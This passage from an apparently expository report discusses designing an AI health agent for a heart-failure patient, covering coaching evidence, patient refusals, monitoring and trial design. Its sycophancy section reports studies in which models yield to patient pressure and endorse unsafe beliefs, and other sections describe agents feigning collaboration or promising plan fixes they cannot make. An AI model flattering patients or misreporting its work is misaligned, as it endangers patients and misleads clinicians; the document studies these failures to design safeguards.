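The best evidence that such conversations can change behaviour comes from *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026), a trial at three primary care centres in Hong Kong. Researchers randomly assigned 627 adults aged 45 to 75, with or at risk of high blood pressure or diabetes, to usual care alone or with 12 weeks of an automated chatbot. At 12 weeks, the chatbot group was doing more physical activity than the usual-care group, equivalent to roughly two and a half hours of brisk walking a week, and eating about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day. The effects were still present at nine months, and there were no serious adverse events.

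These participants were closer to Joan in age and health than those in the other studies. The result is encouraging, but the analysis included only 460 of the 627 people, and everyone knew who had the chatbot. The comparison with usual care also can't show that motivational interviewing was responsible for the result, since a chatbot that gave plain instructions for 12 weeks might have worked too. In the Stanford study, where the comparison group had a good app, the conversational coach produced no detectable increase in activity over that group.

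None of these studies tested joint planning by people recovering from a hospital stay for heart failure. Their results are enough reason to offer Joan the Saturday session, since it is likely to produce clearer plans and she may well prefer it to a weekly list of instructions, but not enough to expect it to keep her out of hospital.

### A training rubric that penalises "you should"

A developer might try to improve the Saturday sessions by training the agent on motivational interviewing. Long and colleagues trained an AI coach this way by having it talk to a simulated client while another model scored each of the coach's replies from 1 to 5 for drawing out motivation, keeping the conversation safe and listening accurately. They also trained the client to be harder to coach. After training, the coach made errors in 0.33% of its sentences.

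The scoring rubric penalises giving orders. A reply containing "you should" or "you need to" can score no more than 2 for safety, whatever state the client is in. The same cap applies to unsolicited advice and to several questions in a row. By that standard, the agent was wrong to tell Joan that she should call 911 for severe breathlessness.

An agent trained this way could be dangerous in Joan's first weeks at home. Suppose that on the Thursday when her weight jumped, Joan had said she was frightened because she couldn't lie flat. When a client is in distress, the rubric counts problem-solving, advice and reassurance as mistakes and rewards naming the feeling. The coach would have learned to say only something like "Lying there struggling for breath must have been terrifying." Joan would have needed someone to ask about her breathing and get the nurse on the phone.

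Long and colleagues wrote the rubric for coaching on exercise, food, sleep and stress, where it makes more sense. A developer could adapt it, because the judge already identifies the client's state before scoring. If that step also included the agent's current role and any clinical warning signs, the judge could reward a clear instruction when Joan needs one. The safety floor should also operate outside the coaching model, since Joan may mention halfway through a chat about a choir trip that she slept on three pillows.

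The scores warrant some caution. A trained practitioner agreed with the AI judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies, but the researchers had picked pairs in which the judge saw a large difference. Srinivas and colleagues compared a different AI rater with human experts on motivational interviewing questions and found no agreement. Long and colleagues also used only simulated clients, so they showed that a model can learn the rubric but did not show that patients benefit.

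### False collaboration

An agent can complete every step of a planning session without giving the patient any real say. For example, when Joan says she would like to go swimming, the agent might ask whether she would rather walk on Mondays, on Wednesdays or on both. The agent has already chosen walking, so she can only choose the days. To check whether patients' wishes affect the plan, the clinic could run the session twice, with simulated patients who have the same readings but opposite wishes, and see whether the plans differ.

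Endless questions are another form. The agent asks what the festival means to Joan, how she would feel if she missed it and what a good trip would look like, and after ten minutes she still doesn't know what to do about the tablet. Participants in the Google study abandoned conversations like this. The agent should ask a question only if it has some idea of how the answer could change the options, and otherwise move on.

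The agent may also agree with whatever the patient says. One user of the Stanford app complained that the coach "just took whatever I said" and never pushed for more the way a good trainer would. Another complained that it kept offering to make the plan easier. If Joan says she has given up her walks because her heart needs rest, replying "It's great that you're listening to your body" sounds supportive but leaves her with a mistaken belief. The agent should instead tell her that her cardiologist has approved a 20-minute walk and ask whether something has changed. Agreeing to something unsafe is more serious, and the agent needs firmer rules for it.

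Finally, the agent can accept the patient's choice and then fail to act on it. The Stanford coach sometimes made errors when it edited a user's plan, and then promised to fix them later, which it couldn't do. Joan should therefore see the saved plan before the session ends, with the five o'clock tablet and a note that the nurse hasn't confirmed it yet.

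## Handling disagreement between the patient and the clinical plan

In month four, Joan tells the agent that she won't take Sunday's water tablet because she'll be at her sister's 70th birthday party, with forty people in a house with one toilet. She adds that she doesn't want to discuss it.

The agent could go along with Joan and tell nobody, argue with her, inform the nurse, or help her and the clinic settle the question between them. Each response reduces safety, trust or someone's control over a decision that is properly theirs, and these losses change with what is at stake.

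### Skipping a water tablet for a birthday lunch

If the agent quietly switches off Sunday's reminder, Joan keeps control of her day and probably likes the agent better for it. But if her weight is up a kilo on Monday, the nurse will see the gain without knowing the reason, and the cardiologist might raise the dose of a tablet that Joan hadn't taken.

Arguing with Joan is little better. Her first week at home showed that a missed tablet can matter, but she has been stable for weeks since then, so one missed dose is much less likely to put her in hospital. If the agent presses her anyway, she learns to report the next missed dose as taken. Informing the nurse without telling Joan keeps her safer that weekend, but when the nurse rings during the party, Joan will realise that the agent reported her and may trust it less.

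The agent should first look for a change that the plan allows. Joan could take the tablet at five in the morning, as she planned to for the choir trip, and be past the worst of its effects before lunch. If she still says no, the agent reminds her not to double Monday's dose, tells her that the nurse will see the missed tablet and the reason, and drops the subject. If she were already more breathless than usual or close to her weight limit, the nurse would need to ring her before the party.

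### Stopping a drug that makes her tired

In month five, Joan wants to stop her beta-blocker, a heart failure drug that slows the heart, because she has been falling asleep in the afternoons since the cardiologist raised the dose. She may well be right that the higher dose is making her tired. But tiredness can also mean that her heart failure is getting worse, and stopping a beta-blocker suddenly can be dangerous.

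| Response | Safety | Trust | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go along silently | Joan may stop overnight, and nobody looks for another cause | High until something goes wrong, then lost with Joan and the clinic | Joan chooses without hearing her other options; the cardiologist doesn't know there is a choice |
| Argue | She may keep taking the drug, or only say that she does | Falls each time she has to repeat the complaint | The agent takes the clinic's side in a question about how she lives |
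| Inform the cardiologist | Someone can act, but only on the agent's version | Depends on whether Joan knew it would report | The cardiologist defines the problem alone |
| Bring both together | Good if it happens within days | Both see the same facts | Joan says what she can live with; the cardiologist says what is safe |

Bringing them together takes clinic time, which is why it would be excessive for the birthday lunch. Here it is worth the trouble. The agent drafts a short note, and Joan corrects it before it goes:

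"Joan wants to stop her beta-blocker. She fell asleep before 4 p.m. on 11 of the 14 days since the dose went up, compared with 2 of the 14 days before. Her weight is steady and she reports no new breathlessness. She could put up with two bad afternoons a week, but not with missing choir. She has agreed to keep taking it until Thursday. Can you speak to her by then?"

The cardiologist might lower the dose, raise it more slowly or find a different cause. Until she decides, the agent gives no advice on cutting down and tells Joan that the prescription still stands. If Joan has already stopped, the nurse needs to know the same day.

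### An informed refusal

By month nine, Joan has tried two lower doses and another drug. She decides to stop everything except the water tablet, which helps her breathe. She would rather have fewer months and be awake for them. The cardiologist has explained twice what is likely to happen, once with Joan's daughter in the room, and has told Joan how to stop safely. The cardiologist is satisfied that Joan understands and is able to decide, but thinks she is making a mistake.

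This is the hardest case for an agent because three tablets will go unticked each day, and its records will show a patient failing. A reminder that was neutral in month two is now an argument against a settled decision, and Joan would hear it every morning. Daily alerts would give the nurse no new information. But the agent also shouldn't delete the tablets from the plan on Joan's word alone, because it then couldn't tell this decision from the one she nearly made in month five.

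The cardiologist therefore changes the plan, and the agent follows the new one. It stops the reminders and no longer counts those tablets as missed. Joan and the cardiologist should talk once more to settle what the agent is still for: which symptoms she wants help with, whether she still wants to weigh herself, whom to call if she can't breathe, and when the cardiologist will ask whether she has changed her mind. The agent should leave that last question to the cardiologist and not look for a better moment to raise it, because it has months of Joan's conversations and is good at persuasion.

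Joan can stop all monitoring if she wants. The agent then tells the nurse that monitoring has stopped, so that nobody takes a lack of reports as a sign that Joan is well.

A patient who refuses treatment can seem well informed but be relying on mistaken information. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist with a usually slow-moving leukaemia. He put off treatment because he became convinced, partly through AI tools, that he had a rare complication and that treatment would worsen it. His oncologist saw no sign of the complication and at first didn't know that Riley was consulting AI. When Riley's son sent the AI report to two researchers whose work it cited, one could not recognise his own study in the summary. Riley eventually agreed to treatment, but by then he was too frail to continue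 it, and he died in December 2025. His son doesn't claim that AI killed him, since Riley distrusted doctors and might have refused anyway.

Riley had the right to refuse, but he didn't have an accurate account of what he was refusing. An agent can't certify that a patient has an accurate account, but it can compare her reasons with her record. If Joan said she was stopping her tablets because they had ruined her kidneys, but her last three blood tests were normal, the agent should tell her once that the results were normal and ask the cardiologist to go over them with her. If a patient's reason is mistaken, the discussion should continue, but the decision is still hers.

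### Rules for refusals and reports

The three cases suggest four rules:

- The agent never rewrites a clinician's order. It can record that Joan isn't following one, but it can't tell her that the order has changed until a clinician changes it.
- Once a clinician has confirmed that a refusal is informed, the agent treats it as part of the plan and doesn't try to correct it.
- The agent tells Joan what it will report before she confides in it.
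- It escalates danger in either role, even if she asks it not to.

"Danger" has to be defined by a written list of signs, such as chest pain, fainting, severe breathlessness at rest or talk of suicide. If the agent decides case by case what counts as danger, Joan can't predict what it will report to the nurse. When the agent escalates, it gets a human to her quickly, but she keeps the right to refuse what that person offers. She can also agree beforehand with the cardiologist on a different response.

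The notice about reporting can be short: "Your nurse sees your weight, your symptoms and any heart tablet you miss or stop. She doesn't see anything else we say unless you ask me to send it. If you may be in immediate danger, I'll tell her no matter what we've agreed." Joan should read this on the first day, but she will have forgotten it by month four. If she types, "Can I tell you something without it going to the clinic?", the agent has to explain what it can't keep private before she continues.

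### The case for a mediating agent

In *Rethinking Health Agents*, Ray-Yuan Chung, Xuhai Xu and Ari Pollack make the strongest argument for bringing the parties together. They use the fictional case of Alex, a 16-year-old who has chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure but feels well. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked the case for realism. The clinic tells Alex to follow a strict low-salt diet, and he and his parent agree without raising any concerns.

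The diet works for Alex at home but not at school, where refusing cafeteria food and his friends' snacks makes him feel isolated. His parent asks a general chatbot for low-salt meals and gets sensible recipes that don't suit the family's usual food, budget or schedule. Alex starts eating chips after practice. The family plays down these lapses, his parent insists harder on the diet, and by the next appointment Alex isn't following the plan.

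In the story, the clinician wants to protect Alex's kidneys, the parent wants him safe, and Alex wants a normal life. These aims are all reasonable, but the three never compare them. Chung, Xu and Pollack explain the failure with "team situational awareness", an idea from aviation. Each member of a team needs to perceive the facts relevant to their job, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next. Alex knows about the cafeteria and the clinician knows what salt does to kidneys, but neither knows both, so neither can predict that Alex won't keep to the diet.

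The proposed agent would help Alex log meals with little effort and ask which situations were hardest. Before the appointment, it would summarise his blood pressure and those difficulties. During the appointment, it might project his blood pressure under strict and partial adherence, so that everyone could discuss a diet he would keep to. This would preserve Alex's agency while leaving the clinician with authority over the decision.

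Like the fictional Alex, many real patients stay silent. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults online. In the sample aged 50 and over, 61.4% had at some time withheld at least one of seven kinds of information from a clinician. They most often hid that they disagreed with a recommendation (31.4%), followed by not having understood the instructions (24.3%). Some (17.6%) had hidden that they weren't taking a medicine as prescribed. An agent that helped patients say they disagree would address the most common kind of nondisclosure in this sample.

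Some evidence also suggests that giving AI to only the patient or only the physician can strain their relationship. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients who had booked appointments, those with access to a chatbot reported less smooth communication with their physician and less intention to follow the physician's advice. Their physicians, however, were more likely to say that patients described symptoms very clearly (24.8%, compared with 19.4% without the chatbot). Patients' attendance and observable follow-through hardly changed, so the harm was to how they felt about the visit.

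In *In the Middle, Not on Top*, Gong, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied CLEAR, a system that helps patients and providers exchange messages. They found that it did some of the interpreting for them and reduced friction, but they also warn that such a system has the power to frame what each side hears. Joan's agent could describe her as "struggling with adherence" or as "too tired to live normally on this dose", and the cardiologist would probably respond differently to each. Letting Joan correct the note before the agent sends it is a partial remedy. The cardiologist's reply should also reach her unedited, because the agent could frame that too.

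The mediation proposal is persuasive about the problem but much less helpful when the parties understand each other perfectly and still disagree, as Joan and her cardiologist do in month nine. Chung, Xu and Pollack ask how an agent should respond when its suggestions conflict with a clinician's recommendation or a caregiver's preference, and they leave the answer to future research. They also want the agent to produce summaries that everyone involved can see, though Alex might reasonably ask whether those summaries would include the chips.

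### Surveillance and what patients stop saying

People often tell software things they wouldn't tell another person. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) confided in chatbots this way because it felt private and free of judgement. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI support for health habits, one participant told the AI things they wouldn't want to bother friends with.

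That openness may depend on believing that nobody else is listening. A user of the menstrual health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) said she would adjust her questions depending on the gender of whoever might read them. In *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), one person felt uneasy about not knowing who could see the answers, and another considered lying to a chatbot about flossing, which is less sensitive than what Joan has to hide.

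Privacy law doesn't remove this worry. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't protect conversations with general chatbots. It would normally cover a hospital's own agent, but it mainly keeps outsiders away from Joan's records, and the nurse she would rather not tell about the skipped tablet isn't an outsider.

Digital pills, which contain a sensor that signals when the patient has swallowed them, offer a close comparison. Clinicians can look up the result. Chevance, Fortel and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of and Willingness to Take Digital Pills*, asked 2,005 French adults and 246 health professionals about them. Only 35.3% of the patients with long-term conditions and 15.8% of the professionals were willing to take one. About 15% of all respondents raised concerns about policing. Respondents were reacting to a description, though,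 and people may feel differently about a device once they have used it.

Some evidence from actual use is more favourable. In *Pilot evaluation of a second-generation electronic pill box for adherence to Bedaquiline*, a South African study of people with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis, most participants didn't mind that staff could see when they opened the box. Many took it as a sign that someone cared, although one participant said, "if you miss the correct time you become very scared." *Influences on Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy (ART) in Early-Stage HIV Disease* found both reactions in Uganda and South Africa, where being watched motivated people either because it felt like care or because they wanted to avoid being challenged about missed doses. If Joan wanted to avoid being challenged, she could take her tablets or get better at pretending she had taken them.

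Telling patients what will be reported seems to put them off less than not mentioning confidentiality at all. In a 1997 trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with stated limits, or didn't mention it. Afterwards, 72% said they would return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, 62% to the one who stated limits, and 53% to the one who didn't mention it. Either promise also raised the share willing to discuss sensitive subjects, from 39% to 46.5%. The teenagers were judging an imaginary visit, and Joan is 72, so the exact percentages won't carry over.

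None of these studies compared what patients told an agent before and after it began reporting to their clinic, so the worry about surveillance is plausible but unmeasured. It is still a reason for the clinic to have the agent report as little as safety allows, and for the nurse to react carefully to what patients admit. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, people's most common reason for hiding something was not wanting to be judged or lectured. If Joan admits to skipping a tablet and the nurse lectures her, she probably won't admit to the next one, however well the agent worded its notice.

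Total secrecy can be worse. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts. It encouraged her to seek professional help, but her therapist and parents never learned how serious her condition was, and she died by suicide in February 2025. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her. OpenAI's later Trusted Contact feature tells the user's chosen contact the general reason for concern but doesn't share the transcript, which is a good pattern for Joan's agent too. A suicide prevention expert told NPR that nothing stops a user from opening another account without a contact. An agent that reports too freely would encourage similar evasion, and the clinic would miss the patients who most need help.

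### Models that give in under pressure

So far we have assumed that the agent responds correctly when Joan disagrees. A language model might not, because models tend to say what users want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a patient presses the model to accept an unsafe belief. The patient first asks a question, then cites personal experience, then friends and family, then something read online, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, 5.9% of first replies agreed with the unsafe belief. After the first push, 58.5% did, and by the fifth reply, 75.7% did. The most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini, still gave in at least once in half of its conversations. Models did worst when patients played down symptoms that needed medical attention, as Joan does when she blames the stairs for her breathlessness.

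Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) report far lower rates in *Why LLMs Give In*, based on 1.2 million trials with five open models. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the false claim was part of the opening question. Their users pushed back only once, and the questions were factual ones taken from government health websites. Joy and Farhan also counted a reply as unsafe if it added warnings but still supported the belief. The true rate for an agent like Joan's could lie anywhere between the two studies' figures.

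Newer models do better, but they still sometimes adopt a patient's wrong diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient only voiced doubt and didn't suggest another diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Most changes came right after the first objection, so limiting the length of a conversation wouldn't prevent them.

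Moving to a collaborative role makes this harder to control. In week one, the agent gives an instruction and one reminder, then passes a refusal to the nurse. By month four, it asks Joan for her view first, invites her to object, and is supposed to adjust when she does. She can push again every Saturday. A model that already yields too easily will have difficulty distinguishing between Joan choosing a different time for the tablet and Joan persuading it to drop the tablet.

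A friendlier manner can add to the problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions' error rate on medical questions was 8.6 percentage points higher. Across all the topics tested, the gap was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. Models retrained to sound cold mostly kept their accuracy. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect, so a developer would do better to ask for courtesy in the instructions than to train a model to sound warm.

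An agent's memory of a patient may also make it more likely to agree with her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how models advised them on personal dilemmas. A stored profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% with Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference with GPT 5.1. Joan's agent will work with her for much longer than two weeks, but the GPT 5.1 result at least suggests that an agent can remember someone without becoming more agreeable.

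Instructions alone won't prevent unsafe agreement. In Joy and Farhan's tests, telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced it from about 58% of replies to 44%. Giving the model the correct answer isn't enough either. In Ping and colleagues' tests, models that had the answer still gave in to 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without it. A developer who pastes Joan's care plan into the prompt therefore shouldn't rely on the model to stick to it.

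Keeping the prescription in the rule-based part of the software that holds the doses is safer, because conversation can't change it there. Joan can change the agent's record of her wishes by telling it, but only a clinician's order can change its record of her treatment, and only a new reading or symptom can change its assessment of her condition. Repeating herself isn't enough to change either of those. To catch reversals caused by repetition alone, the software can ask the model to identify the new fact whenever it reverses its advice, and pass the conversation to the nurse if there isn't one.

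A mediating agent could also flatter both sides, telling Joan that her cardiologist will surely understand and telling the cardiologist that Joan is starting to agree. Ping and colleagues found that a model's odds of giving in to a false claim were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. An agent that defers to whichever side it is talking to isn't mediating their disagreement, which is another reason for both to read the same note.

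### When the patient is right

An agent that resists pressure from a patient is wrong to do so when the patient is correct. Suppose the cardiologist raises Joan's water tablet dose for five days in month seven, but nobody at the clinic enters the end date. On day nine, Joan says the tablet is too strong. She is dizzy when she stands up, and her weight is 2.1 kilos below its usual range. An agent built only to defend the plan would tell her to keep taking the higher dose.

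She is also giving the agent new facts, which is exactly what the simulated patients in the sycophancy tests didn't do. Dizziness with falling weight is already on her list of reasons to contact the clinic the same day. The agent should say that she may be right, ring the nurse before the next dose is due, and send a message that makes the challenge hard to overlook:

"Joan thinks her water tablet dose is too high, and her record supports this. The increase on the 3rd was meant to last five days, and today is day nine. Her weight is down 2.1 kg and she is dizzy on standing. Her next dose is due before two o'clock. Should she take it?"

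The message begins with the discrepancy and ends with a question that someone has to answer. "Patient reports dizziness and has concerns about medication" would also be accurate, but it contains no question, so it could go unanswered until Monday. The nurse should reply with a decision and a reason. If she hasn't replied by one o'clock, the agent calls the next clinician on the list.

Because the agent must not rewrite orders, it can't tell Joan to skip the dose, even though skipping it is probably right. The cardiologist can partly solve this in advance with a written instruction to skip the tablet and ring the clinic if Joan is dizzy and her weight falls below a set figure. The agent could then follow that order, and Joan would be safer on a day when nobody answers the phone.

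Other challenges are less clear-cut. Joan might read about a new heart failure drug and ask why she isn't on it. This is a fair question, because few patients leave hospital with all the recommended drugs. The agent should send her question and current medication list to the cardiologist, and ask them to prescribe the drug or explain why not. If the cardiologist says no, the agent should give Joan the reason and tell her how to get a second opinion, but not keep raising the question on her behalf.

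Sometimes persistence saves a life. Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* tells of Joseph Coates, who had a rare blood disorder and a terminal prognosis. His girlfriend contacted David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who proposed an unusual drug combination generated by an AI model. Coates responded well enough to have a stem cell transplant and is in remission.

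One rescue doesn't show how often patients or their families are right, and the AI in that case was a tool for finding new uses of existing drugs, not a chatbot agreeing with a worried relative. Still, Coates's girlfriend and Joe Riley would have looked much alike to a support agent at the start, because both rejected what the doctors had said. Her challenge went to a physician who could judge it and arrange treatment, while Riley spent months testing his theory mainly against software. An agent can't reliably distinguish such people through conversation alone, but it can send both challenges, with the evidence for and against, to a clinician who can check them early enough to act on the answer.

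## Testing whether the change of role is safe and respects both parties

Joan's clinic has a rule for when the agent steps back, a way to agree on the change, and a routine for the weeks that follow, but no trial supports the whole arrangement. To find out whether it works, the clinic must measure harm to patients, clinicians' control over treatment, and patients' control over their own lives. It needs all three because an agent can do well on one at the expense of another. For example, an agent that sent every reading to the nurse would report every relapse, but the nurse would soon stop reading its messages.

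### What to measure

| Concern | Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unplanned readmission or death within 90 days of the decision about the role | Hospital records and a call to the patient or family |
| Harm | Missed escalation | Clinicians read the week before each readmission, plus a random sample of weeks without an alert |
| Clinical authority | Unauthorised changes | Compare every instruction and action with the orders in force at the time |
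| Clinical authority | Overrides | Count the proposals that clinicians reject or alter, with their reasons |
| Clinical authority | Time to clinician response | Time from alert to decision, with nights and weekends shown separately |
| Clinical authority | Alert load | Alerts per nurse per day, and the share that lead to action |
| Patient autonomy | Perceived choice | Short questionnaire in weeks 2, 10 and 26, from someone outside the clinic |
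| Patient autonomy | Perceived competence | Same questionnaire, with separate questions for each task |
| Patient autonomy | Unaided performance | Two weeks without prompts in month six, for patients in both roles |

A trial needs a strict definition of readmission, because doctors who know which role the agent is in may admit patients more or less readily. *The ManageHF Just-in-Time Adaptive Mobile App Interventions to Promote Self-Management* (Dorsch, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable one for heart failure. The patient must have an unplanned hospital stay of at least 12 hours, show signs such as new breathlessness or swelling, and receive stronger treatment, such as an intravenous diuretic. Joan's clinic should also count readmissions for any cause. If too much diuretic made her dizzy and she fell and broke her hip, her hospital stay would not count as a heart failure readmission,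 but the agent might still have contributed to it.

Like the ALLEVIATE-HF researchers, Dorsch and colleagues used a win ratio, which compares patients in pairs. They compared deaths first, then readmissions, and used quality of life only if neither showed which patient did better. Most patients don't die or return to hospital within 12 weeks, so quality of life decides many of the pairs. An agent could therefore get a good win ratio by making many patients feel better while sending a few more back to hospital. A trial of an agent stepping back should report harm separately.

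Missed escalations are hard to count because the alert log contains only the alerts the agent sent. Clinicians who review the weeks before a readmission should not know which role the agent was in. They also need to review uneventful weeks, because almost any odd remark looks like a warning once they know the patient was readmitted.

Overrides are also hard to interpret. If the nurse never rejects a proposal, the agent may be very good, or she may be approving everything without reading it. During a pilot, the study team can find out by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to her queue and blocking them from reaching patients.

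Patients in both roles need the same two weeks without prompts, because reminders would give those who still get them an unfair advantage. During the test, connected scales would keep sending readings to the nurse, who would still call if one were missing. A patient who does well can go back to her reminders afterwards if she prefers them.

### Why adherence and engagement mislead

Suppose Joan weighs herself on 98% of mornings with a reminder and 93% without one. An agent judged on adherence loses five points when it stops reminding her, and its score doesn't reflect that she now manages alone. If a developer trains the agent to raise that score, it will learn to keep reminding her indefinitely.

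Engagement is a worse measure, because a patient who needs the agent less will use it less. Zheng, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial*, tested a lifestyle app with an automated coach among adults in Singapore at risk of chronic illness. After four weeks, they classed people as non-responders if they completed fewer than six coaching sessions or rated the sessions below four out of five. The aim was to find people who might need a human coach, and the rule is reasonable for that. But by that standard, Joan would count as a failure in month six if she weighed herself, took her tablets and rarely opened the app. Lin and colleagues warn that evaluators who focus on single interactions can mistake a pause for failure.

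Rewarding the agent only for prompting less would create the opposite problem, so the clinic should count the agent's step back as a success only if the patient manages without prompts and comes to no more harm.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Developers can test the agent on simulated patients first, without putting real patients at risk. They can have a language model play a thousand versions of Joan, give each a relapse on a different day, and check that the agent alerts the nurse and returns to firm instructions every time. This is a good way to find broken rules, such as one that leaves a reminder off after a dose change.

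A perfect record in simulated relapses is only weak evidence of safety. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that handles 1,000 simulated relapses without failing could therefore still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to patients who behave like the simulated ones.

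Real people may behave very differently, as Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

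| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it was lost in conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the person never gave it. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other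 was to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated ones, who did better, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. More importantly, the simulated participants' performance on a scenario did not predict how well real people would name conditions, and only weakly predicted how well they would choose a course of action. A developer who used only simulated patients would not have known which scenarios were dangerous.

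The study used models from 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing information, but the study shows why a developer has to check this with real users. The participants were acting out scenarios and weren't ill. Joan is older, tired and inclined to blame the stairs for her breathlessness, so she may be harder to question than they were. Simulated patients are even less useful for testing the change of role, because a language model playing Joan for an afternoon can't form a habit or come to depend on a reminder, as she might over ten weeks.

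### Shadow running and a supervised pilot

In shadow running, which Atman also plans to use, the agent only records what it would have sent, whom it would have alerted and when it would have stepped back. Reviewers then compare these decisions with the nurse's. If the agent would have stepped back in week four while the nurse was still ringing the patient every day, the reviewers need to find out what she knew. The study team also needs a rule for telling the clinic if the agent detects a danger that everyone else has missed.

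Shadow running can't show how patients respond to the agent, because they never hear from it. Finding that out requires a supervised pilot with perhaps 40 patients, in which the nurse approves every change of role and reads the agent's messages the same day.

The clinic should decide in advance what results would justify a larger trial. Zheng and colleagues set six criteria, including keeping at least 75% of participants to the end, and met five. They missed the target for app use, because only 39.5% of participants completed 12 coaching sessions and the target was 70%. Better criteria for Joan's clinic would be that the agent makes no unauthorised changes, that a clinician answers every urgent alert in time, and that patients can explain after the handover what the nurse still checks. Even if none of 40 patients had a serious injury, the true rate could still be more than 7% by the rule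 of three, so the pilot can't replace a randomised trial.

### Randomising patients when they are ready

A trial comparing Joan's agent with usual care would not show whether the change of role helped. If patients with the agent did better, it might be because of the early instructions, the later planning or the nurse's phone calls.

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) randomises some or all patients again at a later decision point. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that this design suits treatment plans that branch according to how the patient responds. Zheng and colleagues used it to assign 82 people to the app and 41 to a control app. After four weeks, they randomised the 38 non-responders again. Half continued as before, and half were offered three sessions with a human coach.

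That second step tests whether to add support for people who are struggling. To test stepping back, researchers have to randomise the people who are doing well. In the protocol for *Evaluation of a Stepped-Care eHealth HIV Prevention Program*, a trial for adolescent men who have sex with men, participants who respond to a first online programme are randomised to either another programme or follow-up only.

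For patients like Joan, the trial could run as follows:

1. At discharge, two thirds of patients receive the directive agent and one third receive usual care.
2. From day 28, the clinic checks whether each patient with the agent is stable, can weigh herself unprompted and is willing to accept either role.
3. As soon as a patient meets all three conditions, the trial randomises her again. The agent either steps back and starts joint planning or continues to direct her. The safety floor is the same in both groups.
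4. Patients who still aren't stable or able by day 70 are also randomised again, to the same agent alone or with a weekly call from a nurse.
5. Researchers count readmissions and deaths for 90 days after the second randomisation. The two weeks without prompts come after that, so that they can't affect the count.

Step 3 tests the change of role. Step 1 tests whether the agent is worth having. The results of Tele-HF and BEAT-HF are good reason to check this. Step 4 gives the clinic something to offer patients who aren't ready for the change.

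The design also lets researchers compare whole strategies, such as directing everyone at first, then stepping back from those who are ready and adding a nurse for the rest. *Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART) to identify optimal sequences* simulated trials of an app and a nurse's phone service for people starting insulin. With the same number of patients, a SMART was more likely than the comparison randomised trial to identify the best strategy.

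Randomly assigning the agent's role conflicts with letting the patient agree to it, so the trial can include only patients who would accept either role. It should follow those who wouldn't as a separate group. Joan must also remain free to ask for her reminders back. If many patients do that, the two groups will receive similar care and have similar results, which could make stepping back look safer than it is. Researchers should also compare only the patients whose agent kept its assigned role, although that comparison is less reliable because those patients may differ in other ways.

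### Randomising single messages

A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant many times. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, which researchers could randomise over 100 times for each participant in a four-month study. After each randomisation, researchers measure a short-term result. In the protocol for *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, that result is whether the participant logs a meal within two hours. The researchers will also check whether reminders lose their effect over time.

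The agent could toss a virtual coin each morning for 60 days to decide whether to send Joan's 7.30 reminder, and record whether she enters a weight before 8.30, when the backup goes out. If she did so on 29 of 30 mornings with the reminder and 27 of 30 without it, the reminder would be making little difference. A patient who entered a weight on 29 of 30 mornings with the reminder but only 15 of 30 without it would still need it.

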